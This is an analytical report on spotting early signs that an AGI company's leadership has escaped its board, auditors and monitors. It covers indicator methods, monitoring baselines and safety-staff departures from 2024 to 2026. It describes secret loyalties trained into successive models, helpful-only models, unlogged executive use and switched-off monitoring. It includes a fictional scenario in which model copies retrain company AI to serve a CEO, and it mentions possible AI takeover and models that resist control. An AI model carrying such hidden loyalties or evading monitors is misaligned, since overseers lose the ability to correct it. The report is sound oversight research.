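# Early-warning indicators of capture inside an AGI developer

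## What capture means and what an early warning has to do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build it. At such a company, the chief executive and a few senior staff make most of the large decisions, and other people and rules exist to restrain them. The company is captured when a leader or small group directs it and the bodies meant to restrain them can no longer do so in practice. This can happen whatever the leaders intend, and even while every charter and committee still exists on paper.

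A check is a person, body or rule that can detect, delay, stop or reverse a decision of the developer's leadership. The usual ones are these:

- The board of directors appoints the chief executive, approves major decisions and can dismiss the chief executive.
- Some developers also have trustees or a nonprofit parent, with a say in who sits on the board and a duty to a public mission.
- Oversight teams are staff who test, question or block the developer's own work on safety grounds. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a set of proposals for a single large AGI effort, recommends internal auditors and a risk-monitoring team separate from the staff who manage the risks.
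- Outside testers are organisations the developer does not control, which examine its models or practices.
- Regulators can demand information and, where the law allows, impose penalties or forbid a practice.
- Employees can refuse an order, resign over it or report it.

These checks differ in strength. An outside tester can usually only detect a problem, while a board can reverse the decision that caused it.

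Open defiance occurs when leaders visibly refuse or override a check that has formal authority over them. For example, a chief executive might keep running the company after the board has voted to dismiss him. Anyone could recognise this, but a leader who has already disabled the board has no need to defy it.

### The slow, lawful route

Political science has the closest description of how capture happens. In *On Democratic Backsliding*, Bermeo (2016) uses the term "executive aggrandizement" for a process in which elected leaders weaken the checks on their own power one at a time, through legal channels. Each change passes by a vote or by the decree of a freely elected official, so the leader can claim a democratic mandate for it.

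Her main example is Turkey. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won the 2002 election and passed more than five hundred laws in its first two years. In 2010 a referendum approved two dozen constitutional changes, one of which let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that governs the judiciary, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts. In Ecuador, 82 percent of voters backed Rafael Correa's plan for a constitutional assembly, which then sent the elected Congress into permanent recess and took over its work.

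Abrupt cases, in which an elected leader suspends the constitution outright, have become rare. Bermeo counts five in the 1990s and one between 2000 and 2013. Gradual cases have been numerous over the past twenty years, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

Khaitan, a constitutional scholar, describes how leaders disempower the independent institutions that check them or pack those institutions with loyalists. Both can happen in a company. An oversight team can keep its name but lose its computing budget, and a board can keep all its powers while the chief executive's friends fill its seats.

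Gradual change is also hard to oppose. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard, 2021) draws on sixteen cases and finds that incremental abuses divide and disorient the opposition. The same could happen on a company's board. Directors who object to an early, small change look petty, but if they wait until many changes have accumulated, they may no longer have the votes.

The comparison is more useful for understanding how capture happens than for estimating how likely it is. A chief executive runs a hierarchy designed to concentrate power, unlike a president, whose constitution is designed to divide it, and owners may replace directors for many ordinary reasons. Bermeo notes that some of Erdoğan's measures targeted military and civilian elites whose own democratic credentials were poor, and that even critics saw something democratic in those measures. Similarly, a developer's leadership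 may dismantle a check that worked badly.

### What AI adds

Until now, anyone who wanted to escape checks on their power has needed a lot of help from other people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this need. The paper is about seizing control of a country, but all three risk factors it identifies can arise inside a developer first.

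One is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. People's reluctance to carry out illegal or unethical orders has restrained the powerful throughout history, and a leader who replaces employees with obedient AI systems removes that restraint. The paper's example is a company that builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but management decides against them because they would hurt productivity. Although nobody in the example is plotting anything, the resulting system will carry out orders that are wrong but lawful.

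Another is secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve an institution but works for someone else. A chief executive could tell the company's AI systems to build this loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would then build it into the next, until such models were in use in government and the armed forces. The paper said in April 2025 that it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent model unnoticed, because the training takes so much technical work. If AI does that work, fewer people will be in a position to notice.

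The remaining factor is exclusive access to the most powerful models. A developer may be far ahead of its rivals, and a few executives within it may have far better tools than everyone else. Forethought expects companies to restrict dangerous capabilities even among their own staff, but notes that a chief executive could still demand unmonitored use, citing productivity or legal liability. The factors also reinforce one another. For example, a leader with private use of the best research model is better placed to plant loyalties that nobody else can find.

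*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a fictional scenario from AI Futures Project, shows how these elements could combine. The chief executive of an invented company has an AI model that refuses nothing and keeps no logs. He spends a month collecting administrative permissions, then gets the rest by telling a few submissive employees that he needs them for a confidential inquiry into spies. With monitoring switched off, copies of the model retrain the company's AI systems to serve him. Later that year the government sets up an oversight committee and removes his special access, but this comes too late to make a difference. Members of the group guess that, if AI itself does not take over, the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator is between 2 and 20 percent. The scenario also depends on a power-hungry leader, a company well ahead of its rivals, and AI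 whose goals developers can set but not reliably inspect.

Davidson does not think anyone at the leading companies is planning a coup, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. He expects the danger to build gradually, out of incentives and people's ordinary desire for more influence. All three factors depended on AI far more capable than anything available in April 2025. That gap has since narrowed. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI's leaders were openly invoking the arrival of AGI.

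### Where capture ends and other troubles begin

Commercial drift is the easiest thing to mistake for capture. In drift, customers, investors and rivals pull a company away from its safety promises without anyone having to disable a check. Axios describes a debate inside OpenAI over how fast the race can safely go, which is what drift looks like when staff can still argue about it. Suppose a developer releases a model over its oversight team's objection because a rival released one the week before. If the directors knew of the objection and chose to allow the release, the company has drifted. If they learned of it only afterwards because executives had kept it from them, the case has moved towards capture. The distinction depends on whether the check could have acted, which is hard to observe because a check that nobody uses looks the same as one that no longer works until somebody tries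 it.

Regulatory capture occurs when a public agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes a hypothetical company, Apex AI, that wins three of the nine seats on the government council directing American AI development and also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. As long as Apex's own board can overrule its executives, this is only regulatory capture, because the company as a whole has escaped an outside restraint. But it also removes one of the checks on the people who run Apex.

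Founder control is harder to classify. A founder who has held most of the voting shares from the start can replace the board at will, and everyone who invested knew it. That board never had the power to restrain the founder, so there was nothing to capture in this respect, although outsiders may be no safer. OpenAI's founders argued about such an arrangement. The AI Futures Project quotes an email, made public through the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, in which co-founder Ilya Sutskever objected to "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". He was worried about what the structure would permit, before anyone had misused it. It is harder to judge a founder who acquires that kind of control midway, with the board's lawful consent. If the other checks cannot make up for the loss, this is capture even though it is legal.

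An AI takeover in progress may be impossible to tell apart from capture. The AI Futures Project says that a chief executive seizing power with loyal AI, and an AI that exploits the chief executive and later turns on him, look "basically identical from the outside". Both would produce the same warning signs, such as disabled monitors and unlogged use of a model. The remedies differ, because dismissing the chief executive would deal with only the first.

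### The case for a strong executive

Many people would say that firm control at the top is how companies normally work. Shareholders want someone to make decisions, and if they dislike the results they can vote out directors, sue or sell their shares. Forethought accepts that institutional leaders have legitimate authority, so it finds it hard to specify when an AI system should disobey them.

Strong control may also be safer. A chief executive with undisputed authority can quickly cancel a dangerous launch, while a divided board might not reach a decision before the release. Restricting the most hazardous capabilities to a few people makes theft and misuse less likely. 80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, but it lists as counter-arguments that concentration might reduce other risks from AI and that efforts to prevent it could backfire.

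These arguments are strong enough that a forceful chief executive should not count as evidence of capture. But they justify only control that somebody can still take away. Accountability to owners works as a check only while the owners know what is going on and can change decisions with their votes. The safety argument assumes that the leader's judgement is good and will stay good, but under capture nobody can correct that judgement if it fails.

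### What a warning is made of

Military intelligence analysts have spent decades trying to detect preparations that an opponent would prefer to hide, and two of their terms are useful here. An indicator is a type of event, named in advance, that would be more likely if capture were under way, such as the head of an oversight team leaving and the post staying empty for three months. An indication is a documented case of an indicator occurring, such as a dated record of this happening at a particular company.

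The distinction comes from warning analysts such as Cynthia Grabo, who worked for the US government. Her *Anticipating Surprise* (2002) defines an indicator as a known or theoretical step that an adversary may take in preparing for hostilities. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies the method to AI systems that escape human control and adds a scale of warning levels. It pairs the two terms with the questions "What should we watch for?" and "What are we seeing happen?" Naming the events beforehand matters because people readily fit whatever they see into a story they already believe.

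Grabo's definition assumes an adversary with a plan, but a developer's leaders may not have one. Indicators of capture therefore have to describe what happens to the checks on those leaders, rather than the leaders' motives. Her description of a warning as a hypothesis that "can be neither confirmed nor refuted until it is too late" still applies.

Lead time is the interval between an indication and the point after which the checks can no longer act. It is not measured to open defiance, because that may come later or never. In the AI Futures story, the chief executive ends up ruling from behind the presidency without defying anyone in public. A quiet spell does not mean that the danger has passed. Grabo observes that there may be fewer indications in the last days or weeks before a surprise attack than in the period before them.

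The base rate is how often a sign appears in companies or years where no capture is under way. Senior people often leave fast-growing companies, so one resignation is weak evidence of capture. Analysts measure the strength of such evidence with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the sign under capture divided by its probability without capture.

*Indicators* (2012), a set of Pherson Associates training slides for law-enforcement intelligence analysts, says that a good indicator is observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique. It also warns that targets learn the indicators and adapt. For an AI developer, a good indicator has to pass four practical tests.

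A useful indicator is observable, meaning that someone outside the leader's circle can see the event and two observers would agree that it happened. A company releasing a model without a safety report meets this standard, but a worsening safety culture does not.

A useful indicator appears early. Proactive Worldwide (2019), a consultancy, ranks indicators by how long before an event they become visible, and gives the lowest rank to information that appears less than a week ahead or during the event. A chief executive's refusal to accept dismissal belongs in the lowest rank.

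A good indicator is specific, meaning that it seldom occurs without capture. Pherson Associates apply this standard to sets of events that would be very unlikely to occur together otherwise, so a set can be specific even if no single event in it is. Reassuring signs can also mislead. Pherson Associates' indicators that one gang dominates an area include a decline in reports of violence between gangs. Similarly, a board may stop disagreeing with its chief executive because it is content or because it has lost a power struggle.

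An early warning also has to be hard to fake, because leaders who know what outsiders are watching can stage reassuring events and hide worrying ones. A company with something to hide can easily make a public pledge to put safety first, but it would risk exposure by letting an outside tester publish findings without its approval.

The tests conflict with one another. Open defiance is visible and specific, but it comes too late. Less detailed briefings to directors might come months earlier, but they happen in private and usually have an innocent explanation.

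## How to choose the signs to watch

One way to find indicators of capture is to list the safeguards that would prevent it, work out what removing each would look like, and choose as indicators the removals that someone could see.

The procedure depends on a record of what existed beforehand. If a company never logged its executives' use of its models, nobody can observe it stopping. A safeguard missing from the start is a weakness, but not evidence that capture is under way. The observer also has to record each removal of a safeguard as an event with a date, such as "the company publishes a risk report without the section on internal monitoring that its last one had".

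Some companies publish enough for an observer to track changes in their safety commitments. Anthropic keeps a public list of every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and marks the changes in several of them. In October 2024 it described planned controls on access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Access would be temporary and require more than one person's authorisation. In May 2025 it amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders from one of its security standards, which had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". An observer would record the date and note that the promise about insiders had become weaker. This is slight evidence of anything worse, since a company may narrow a standard that it cannot yet meet, and Anthropic announced the change itself.

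### From safeguards to signs

Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups recommends safeguards that make a good starting list.

The paper asks developers to disclose what their models can do, including models that only their own staff use, and who uses them, for what and with how much computing power. Where publication would be dangerous, developers should still share the information with many employees, government officials, legislators from all major parties and independent auditors. A shrinking list of recipients would be a sign that this safeguard is being removed. The people dropped from the list would notice, though outsiders might not.

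Another recommendation is to spread decisions among several parties. The board should be strong and independent, employees should keep some influence even after AI could replace them, and government contracts should let either side veto especially dangerous projects. If these safeguards were removed, decisions would go ahead without consent they used to need. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes an arrangement that would make this easier to spot. One team would test each advanced model before staff could use it, and a separate board, preferably of outside experts, would decide whether it could be used and by whom. A model in daily use with no record of that decision would then be a warning sign.

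The right amount of shared access depends on the capability. Forethought would share strategic capabilities widely, AI research capabilities with employees and auditors, and hacking capabilities first with the people who defend critical systems. Narrow access can therefore be a deliberate safeguard. Forethought's firm objection is to a single actor having sole access to a dangerous capability.

Forethought also wants companies to log internal use and review it alongside each user's role, because misuse may show only as a pattern across many sessions. It would give auditors access to a model's internal workings and training data, and ideally to the training code and its change history. An exemption from logging, or an auditor's loss of access, would count as a removal.

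Forethought accepts that a leader determined to gain power could remove many of these protections. A leader acting alone could not remove others, such as government oversight. These are better to base indicators on, because removing them involves a second party who can object in public.

### Davidson's list

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the paper, approached the problem without this procedure when an interviewer asked him what could be tracked. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, he replied, "I don't think I have an amazing answer", and then offered some candidates:

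- the gap in capability between the leading developers, and between them and open-source models
- how far companies share their capabilities with the public, or at least with several trusted institutions
- the revenue and net worth of individual AI companies
- how much government and military work AI does, and how firmly its guardrails prevent lawbreaking and power grabs
- how much the public, the courts and Congress know about the use of dangerous capabilities by companies and the executive branch
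- whether anyone would notice an attempt to make military AI loyal to particular people
- the usual measures of democratic health, such as fair elections and press freedom, along with censorship and surveillance

The interviewer had asked about coups against a government, so much of the list describes the condition of a country. Even the items about companies mostly measure opportunity. A developer's revenue and its lead over rivals determine how much harm its capture could do, but both would also grow at a successful, well-governed company, so their likelihood ratio for capture is close to one. The same is true of how useful AI is for political manoeuvring and how loyal it can be made to one person, two measures the host proposed in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Such measures help to decide which companies to watch closely.

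Two of Davidson's items, the sharing of capabilities and transparency about their use, do describe checks inside or around a developer. The procedure also produces both. Davidson did not rely heavily on the list. He put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent over thirty years, and said that much of his worry came from the speed of AI progress and the weak constraints on companies and the president.

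### The gap between internal and public models

A developer's best internal model is usually ahead of anything it sells, because it has to test a model before releasing it. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. OpenAI also finalised Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. Stix and colleagues also give commercial reasons for the gap to grow. A company may earn more by using a model for AI research than by selling it, and releasing the model lets competitors use it too.

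Outsiders have trouble knowing whether a developer's internal models are stronger than its public ones. They learned of Anthropic's Mythos model in March 2026 through a data leak (Fortune, 2026). That August, the company disclosed a stronger model, Model 2, which it had no plans to release. Staff were using it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it never intends to release.

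The size of the gap depends on how it is measured. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August disclosure, thezvi points out that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on a general capability index, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8 percent against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. The second measure matters more for capture because it bears on how far leaders still depend on their staff. Neither measure is reliable, however, and Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Outsiders are in a worse position still, because they have to infer the gap from published results such as a mathematical proof by an unreleased model.

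A more useful indicator is a model that stays private after the stated reason for withholding it has lapsed. Anthropic's Mythos is a test case. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported in April that the company refused to release it publicly until there were safeguards on its most dangerous capabilities. By late May, Anthropic had made enough progress on safeguards to plan a wide release of comparable models within weeks, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). The next model came in two forms. According to Anthropic's technical description, Fable 5 is for general use and blocks high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 lacks those blocks and goes only to a small number of trusted partners.

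Access widened as the reason for restricting it weakened, as one would expect from a cautious company. But the indicator is flawed because the company decides when its safeguards are good enough, so it could keep citing that reason indefinitely. Observers should write down the condition for release when the company announces it, and treat any later change to the condition as a separate event.

### Who can use the models, and who can see them doing it

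Developers also have models that they never release to the public in any form. Stix and colleagues describe "helpful-only" models, which companies use in research and which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Access to an internal model might extend to the whole company, to selected teams or only to the leadership. Within the leadership, Stix and colleagues distinguish access for executives and the board, for executives without the board, and for the chief executive alone. An observer should care most about whether the board has access, because without it the people with the power to dismiss the chief executive would know less about what that person can do.

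The number of parties whose access to a model the chief executive cannot revoke is more informative than the total number with access. A small total is poor evidence of capture. For example, the few partners with access to Mythos 5 are outside Anthropic, and Forethought would itself give access to hacking skills first to a small group of defenders. One auditor with a contractual right to continued access may be a stronger check than ten partners who depend on the chief executive's goodwill.

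Unlogged internal use became a possible indicator only recently. In April 2025 Stix and colleagues cited evidence that AI companies were not monitoring internal use at all, so a lack of monitoring at any one company meant little. At least one developer now has a baseline. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's disclosure, reports that after-the-fact monitors check all the reasoning output from common agent tools, 25 percent of high-impact actions by common coding agents, and 5 percent of another category of reasoning output. Partial coverage is evidently normal. A fall in these rates would be a weak sign of capture, and an exemption for named executives would be a much stronger one.

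Safeguards also fail by accident. Filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons were off for eleven months, until April 2026, across 133 million contractor chats (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anthropic itself disclosed this in August, along with a case of unrestricted AI agents running unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Neither failure favoured a particular leader. A lapse would be harder to excuse if it covered only senior people's accounts or continued after staff reported it.

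The remaining sign in this group is a few people accumulating permissions. Someone who can single-handedly switch off monitoring, alter training data and open the model weights can change what the company's AI does without anyone's agreement. Forethought recommends dividing such powers among separate human teams, even after AI can do all the development work, and having several people review all the code. The indicator would be one person acquiring a combination of powers that the company's rules had kept separate. Chief executives seldom need such powers for their ordinary work, so this indicator should produce fairly few false alarms.

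Capture inside an AGI developer is nearly impossible for outsiders to see. In the AI Futures Project's scenario of a chief executive's takeover, the decisive steps were invisible from outside the company. Security staff or an auditor with access to the records could see a change in permissions.

Outsiders could watch attestations, which are statements made on a fixed schedule that a named safeguard is still in force. For example, the head of security might sign a statement every three months that nobody can open the model weights alone. If the statements stopped or their wording changed, the public would have a dated event to ask about. Anthropic's published risk reports already work a little like this. The February 2026 report had sections on the monitoring of internal coding work and the security of model weights, and readers would notice if a later report left them out.

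Such statements are more useful when an outsider can check them. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed part of the February report. It saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the authority to request an outside review of these reports. It had not done so for the August report, and thezvi thinks it should next time. The unused authority is not in itself a sign of capture, but regular use would show that it still works.

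### When staff discuss keeping models inside

In late 2026, staff at the two leading companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, a step that could be either a precaution or a way to concentrate power. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the discussions, reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Under one version of the internal-use idea, outsiders could buy products for business, science or mathematics without getting the models themselves.

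A decision to withhold a model is, by itself, very weak evidence of capture. A cautious company would withhold a dangerous model, and so would a leader who wanted sole use of it. Government pressure can also lead a company to hold a model back. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati reported such a request, made on security grounds, in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*.

The reason a company gives is more informative, because observers can compare it with what the company does. If the danger is criminal misuse, keeping the model inside the company deals with much of the problem. That was the worry about Mythos, and part of the reason OpenAI decided in August to slow the release of its Astra model, which posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

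Mills's sources described another danger, that models had become difficult or impossible to control even in internal tests. Withholding such a model from release does little to reduce that danger, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A company that took the danger seriously would also restrict its own use of the model. If it withheld a model as uncontrollable while giving it more of the company's work, its conduct would not match its stated reason. Competition might still explain the mismatch, so the next thing to check is whether the board knew and agreed.

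Employees' fears do not settle the matter either. Those who spoke to Mills worried that executives would choose profits over safety. That is closer to commercial drift than to capture, because a company chasing profit has a motive to release its models. It is mildly reassuring that so many employees know about the models and feel able to argue over them.

An observer could decide now what would count against a company that keeps a model for internal use only. One reasonable rule would be to record a sign of capture if, six months after the company adopts that policy, no outside tester has examined the model, or if directors can get an account of its use only from the chief executive. A company acting from caution could avoid both signs without releasing anything to the public.

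### Scoring the candidates

The table rates each candidate on the four tests from an outsider's position. Nobody has a group of captured developers to compare with uncaptured ones, so the ratings are judgements. Among the signs about models, those rated most specific to capture are also the hardest for outsiders to see. An observer who wants to use them needs a source inside the company, an auditor or a regular attestation.

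| Sign | Observable | Early | Specific | Hard to fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safety leader leaves and the post stays empty for three months | High | Medium | Low | Medium: a compliant successor can fill the post |
| Leaders force out directors who opposed them | High | Low to medium | Medium | Medium: a forced exit can pass for a resignation |
| An oversight team loses staff, budget or computing power relative to the company | Low | High | Medium | Low: published totals can hide the cut |
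| The board gets less information, or gets it later | Low | High | Low to medium | Low |
| The company amends its charter or a policy to weaken a check | High for charters, medium for policies | Medium | Medium | High where the law requires a filing |
| Outside testers get less time or access, or lose the right to publish | Medium | Medium to high | Medium | Medium: testers can speak out unless a contract forbids it |
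| The gap between internal and public models widens | Low to medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| A model stays private after the stated reason lapses | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low: the company can restate the reason |
| Leaders can use an unrestricted model that the board and auditors cannot | Low | High | High | Low without an audit |
| Named leaders gain an exemption from logging | Low | High | High | Low without an audit |
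| One person acquires powers that the rules had kept apart | Low | High | High | Low without an audit |
| A regular attestation stops or its wording weakens | High | Medium | Medium | Medium: a false statement exposes whoever signs it |
| Leaders openly defy a check | High | Low | High | High |

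## Departures and dismissals of safety leaders and directors

When a safety leader leaves an AI developer, outsiders may learn something about the company, and the company loses someone who could have slowed it down. These effects can differ greatly in size, so an exit may reveal almost nothing and still disable an internal check.

Safety leaders see test results and attend meetings that outsiders never hear about. By leaving, they give up a salary, unvested shares and influence over the next model. If they leave anyway, they may have concluded that they could change nothing by staying. How much their departure weakens the developer's internal checks depends on the authority they held. Losing a manager who must approve every release removes a check until someone with the same authority takes over, while losing a famous researcher with no say over releases hardly weakens the checks.

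Unlike a resignation, which reflects the judgement of the person leaving, a dismissal reflects the judgement of the leaders that person was supposed to restrain. Leaders who want to weaken a check have an obvious motive to dismiss its staff. But every employer dismisses some people for misconduct, and some of those people will also have been inconvenient to its leaders.

### Director resignations at listed companies

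The best statistics on exits come from the boards of ordinary listed companies. In *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015) studied independent directors, who neither work for the company nor have business ties to it. Their sample covers 2,282 US companies from 1999 to 2010 and 95,690 director-years (one director serving one company for one year). In an average year, 7.5 percent of these directors left. Because each board has several independent directors, at least one left in 36.8 percent of company-years. Treating every exit as a warning would therefore flag more than a third of companies each year.

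Most of the exits were routine retirements. A director aged 70 or over was about three times as likely to leave in a given year as a younger one. The authors therefore separated "surprise" departures from expected ones, in three ways:

- The simplest measure counts anyone who left before the age of 70.
- The next uses a statistical model to estimate each director's chance of staying another year, based on age, other jobs, new board seats elsewhere, attendance and committee work. A departure is a surprise if the model put that chance above 75 percent.
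- The last adds facts about the company, such as its size, its recent profits and share returns, and whether its chief executive had just left.

The age rule classifies 56 percent of departures as surprises, and each model classifies about 30 percent that way. By the last measure, roughly one company in eight had a surprise departure in a given year.

Trouble followed surprise departures more often than chance would explain. The table shows the results on the last measure for the twelve months after a departure. A restatement is a company's correction of its published accounts, and the study counted only those involving irregularities such as suspected fraud.

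| Event in the next twelve months | Average frequency | Increase after a surprise departure |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement involving irregularities | 1.57% | 0.4 points |
| Shareholder lawsuit alleging securities fraud | 3.78% | 0.9 points |
| A month with an extreme fall in the share price | 13.8% | 1.3 points |
| Any of these, or a badly received acquisition | 18.8% | 3.1 points |

After adjustment for standard risk factors, shares in the affected companies also returned 0.3 to 0.4 percent a month less than shares in companies that lost no independent director, and the affected companies' profitability fell. None of this appeared after expected departures.

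The effects are small, though. The study's figures imply that companies heading for a bad event were only about 1.2 times as likely as others to have had a surprise departure first. With a likelihood ratio that low, a single departure is very weak evidence that a bad event is coming.

The pattern might arise because losing a good director leads a company to make worse decisions, or because directors see trouble coming and leave. Fahlenbrach and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by studying 124 directors who died in office. A death removes a director just as a resignation does, but it has nothing to do with what the director foresaw. Profitability did not fall after the deaths, and bad events were not significantly more common. The researchers conclude that directors mostly leave because they expect trouble and want to protect their reputations or avoid the extra work.

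That conclusion is uncertain because it rests on only 124 deaths. When only sudden deaths are included, the estimated effect on bad events is 3.6 percentage points, which is about as large as the ordinary association but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The results also do not rule out that losing the director contributed to extreme falls in the share price.

The idea that insiders sense trouble early probably carries over to AI developers, where safety leaders see far more than part-time directors do. The size of the effect may not carry over, since fraud suits and restatements are very different from capture. Assuming that a departure itself does little harm would be especially risky. A listed company has other independent directors and a committee to find new ones, while an AI developer may have only one person who both understands a dangerous test result and has the standing to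 stop a launch. The study also has little bearing on dismissals, which its surprise measures were designed to exclude.

Two of its lesser findings are useful for watching AI developers. The first is that directors rarely explain why they leave. In a subsample of 361 announced departures, only two of the surprise leavers cited disagreement with management, and most gave no reason or a personal one such as "too many commitments", so a bland explanation is no reassurance. The second is that departures were rarer where the chief executive owned a lot of stock and where fewer directors were independent, so a lack of departures may mean that the chief executive already controls the board.

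### Exits from AI developers, 2024 to 2026

Safety staff at AI developers are more talkative than company directors, and many have published their reasons for leaving.

The first large cluster of departures was at OpenAI in 2024. In May, co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left within days of each other. They had jointly led the superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Sutskever said he was confident that the company would build AGI safely, and he soon founded his own company. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, 2024) and went to Anthropic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. Another co-founder, John Schulman, moved to Anthropic later that year. By August, around half of OpenAI's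 safety-focused staff had left within a few months.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, gave up shares worth 85 percent of his family's net worth to avoid signing an agreement not to criticise the company. That August, he told Fortune (2024) that staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what could be published. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. Kokotajlo's doubts predated the board dispute of November 2023, after which three safety-minded directors lost their seats.

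Leike's complaint is about priorities, so it is evidence of commercial drift. Kokotajlo's complaint points more toward capture, because researchers who cannot publish their findings can no longer alert outsiders. He also gave up a great deal to speak freely, which makes his account more credible. But he acknowledged that he was guessing at his colleagues' motives.

OpenAI also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, of the superalignment team, that spring. He had written a memo urging better protection of model weights against espionage, and he shared it with the board after a serious security incident. By his account, as summarised in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, HR gave him an official warning for going to the board. The company also questioned him about the team's loyalty before dismissing him. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his departure. If his account is right, the warning is more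 troubling than the dismissal, because the board can't act on problems it doesn't hear about.

Several people left in a single week of February 2026, when CNN described a wave of researchers raising the alarm as they left. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, wrote that "the world is in peril" and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he gave no specific reason for leaving. Anthropic thanked him and said he had not been its head of safety or in charge of its broader safeguards. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its advertising plans, which she feared could lead to the manipulation of users. Both exits are weak evidence about checks on either company's leaders, because Sharma's letter is too vague to interpret and Hitzig objected to a business strategy.

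In the same week, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive who had opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to anything she had raised at work. She called the discrimination accusation "absolutely false". Two co-founders also left xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, within 24 hours, after which half of the founders remained. Musk said he had reorganised the company to speed up growth and had to part ways with some people. So many exits at once could look like a purge or a protest, but xAI was also going through a merger, and a reorganisation before a merger would lead to departures too.

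Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that competition pushes every leading developer to spend too little on safety, and that the problem was "not about one particular company". He worried that a developer could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. His move weakened an internal check on Anthropic and strengthened an external one. Because he blamed the whole industry, his departure is weak evidence about Anthropic's leaders in particular.

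Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in early September received much more attention. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). His note, reproduced in Revkin's *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026), says that he had spent three years on pretraining research, the first and largest stage of building a model. He was not a safety leader, so his exit removed almost no check. AFP's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reported that he was leaving the industry rather than moving to a rival.

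The response from colleagues who stayed may be more informative than the resignation. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right about the danger and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried. Nolan quotes no reply from the company. Staff who feared dismissal for dissent would probably not write such things under their own names, so the episode is mildly reassuring about Anthropic's internal checks, even though Hubinger's and Marks's statements about AI were alarming.

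David Robinson announced his resignation from OpenAI in an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He had led transparency work on the safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) adds that he had been there for three and a half years and wrote the safety reports for twelve launches. In his view, the company rushes from one launch to the next without enough care and should adopt the backups and slow planning used at nuclear power plants. A week later he told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

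OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. The company had shelved the launch of a new Astra model that same week after the model failed the company's own safety tests (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*), so someone at OpenAI could evidently still stop a release.

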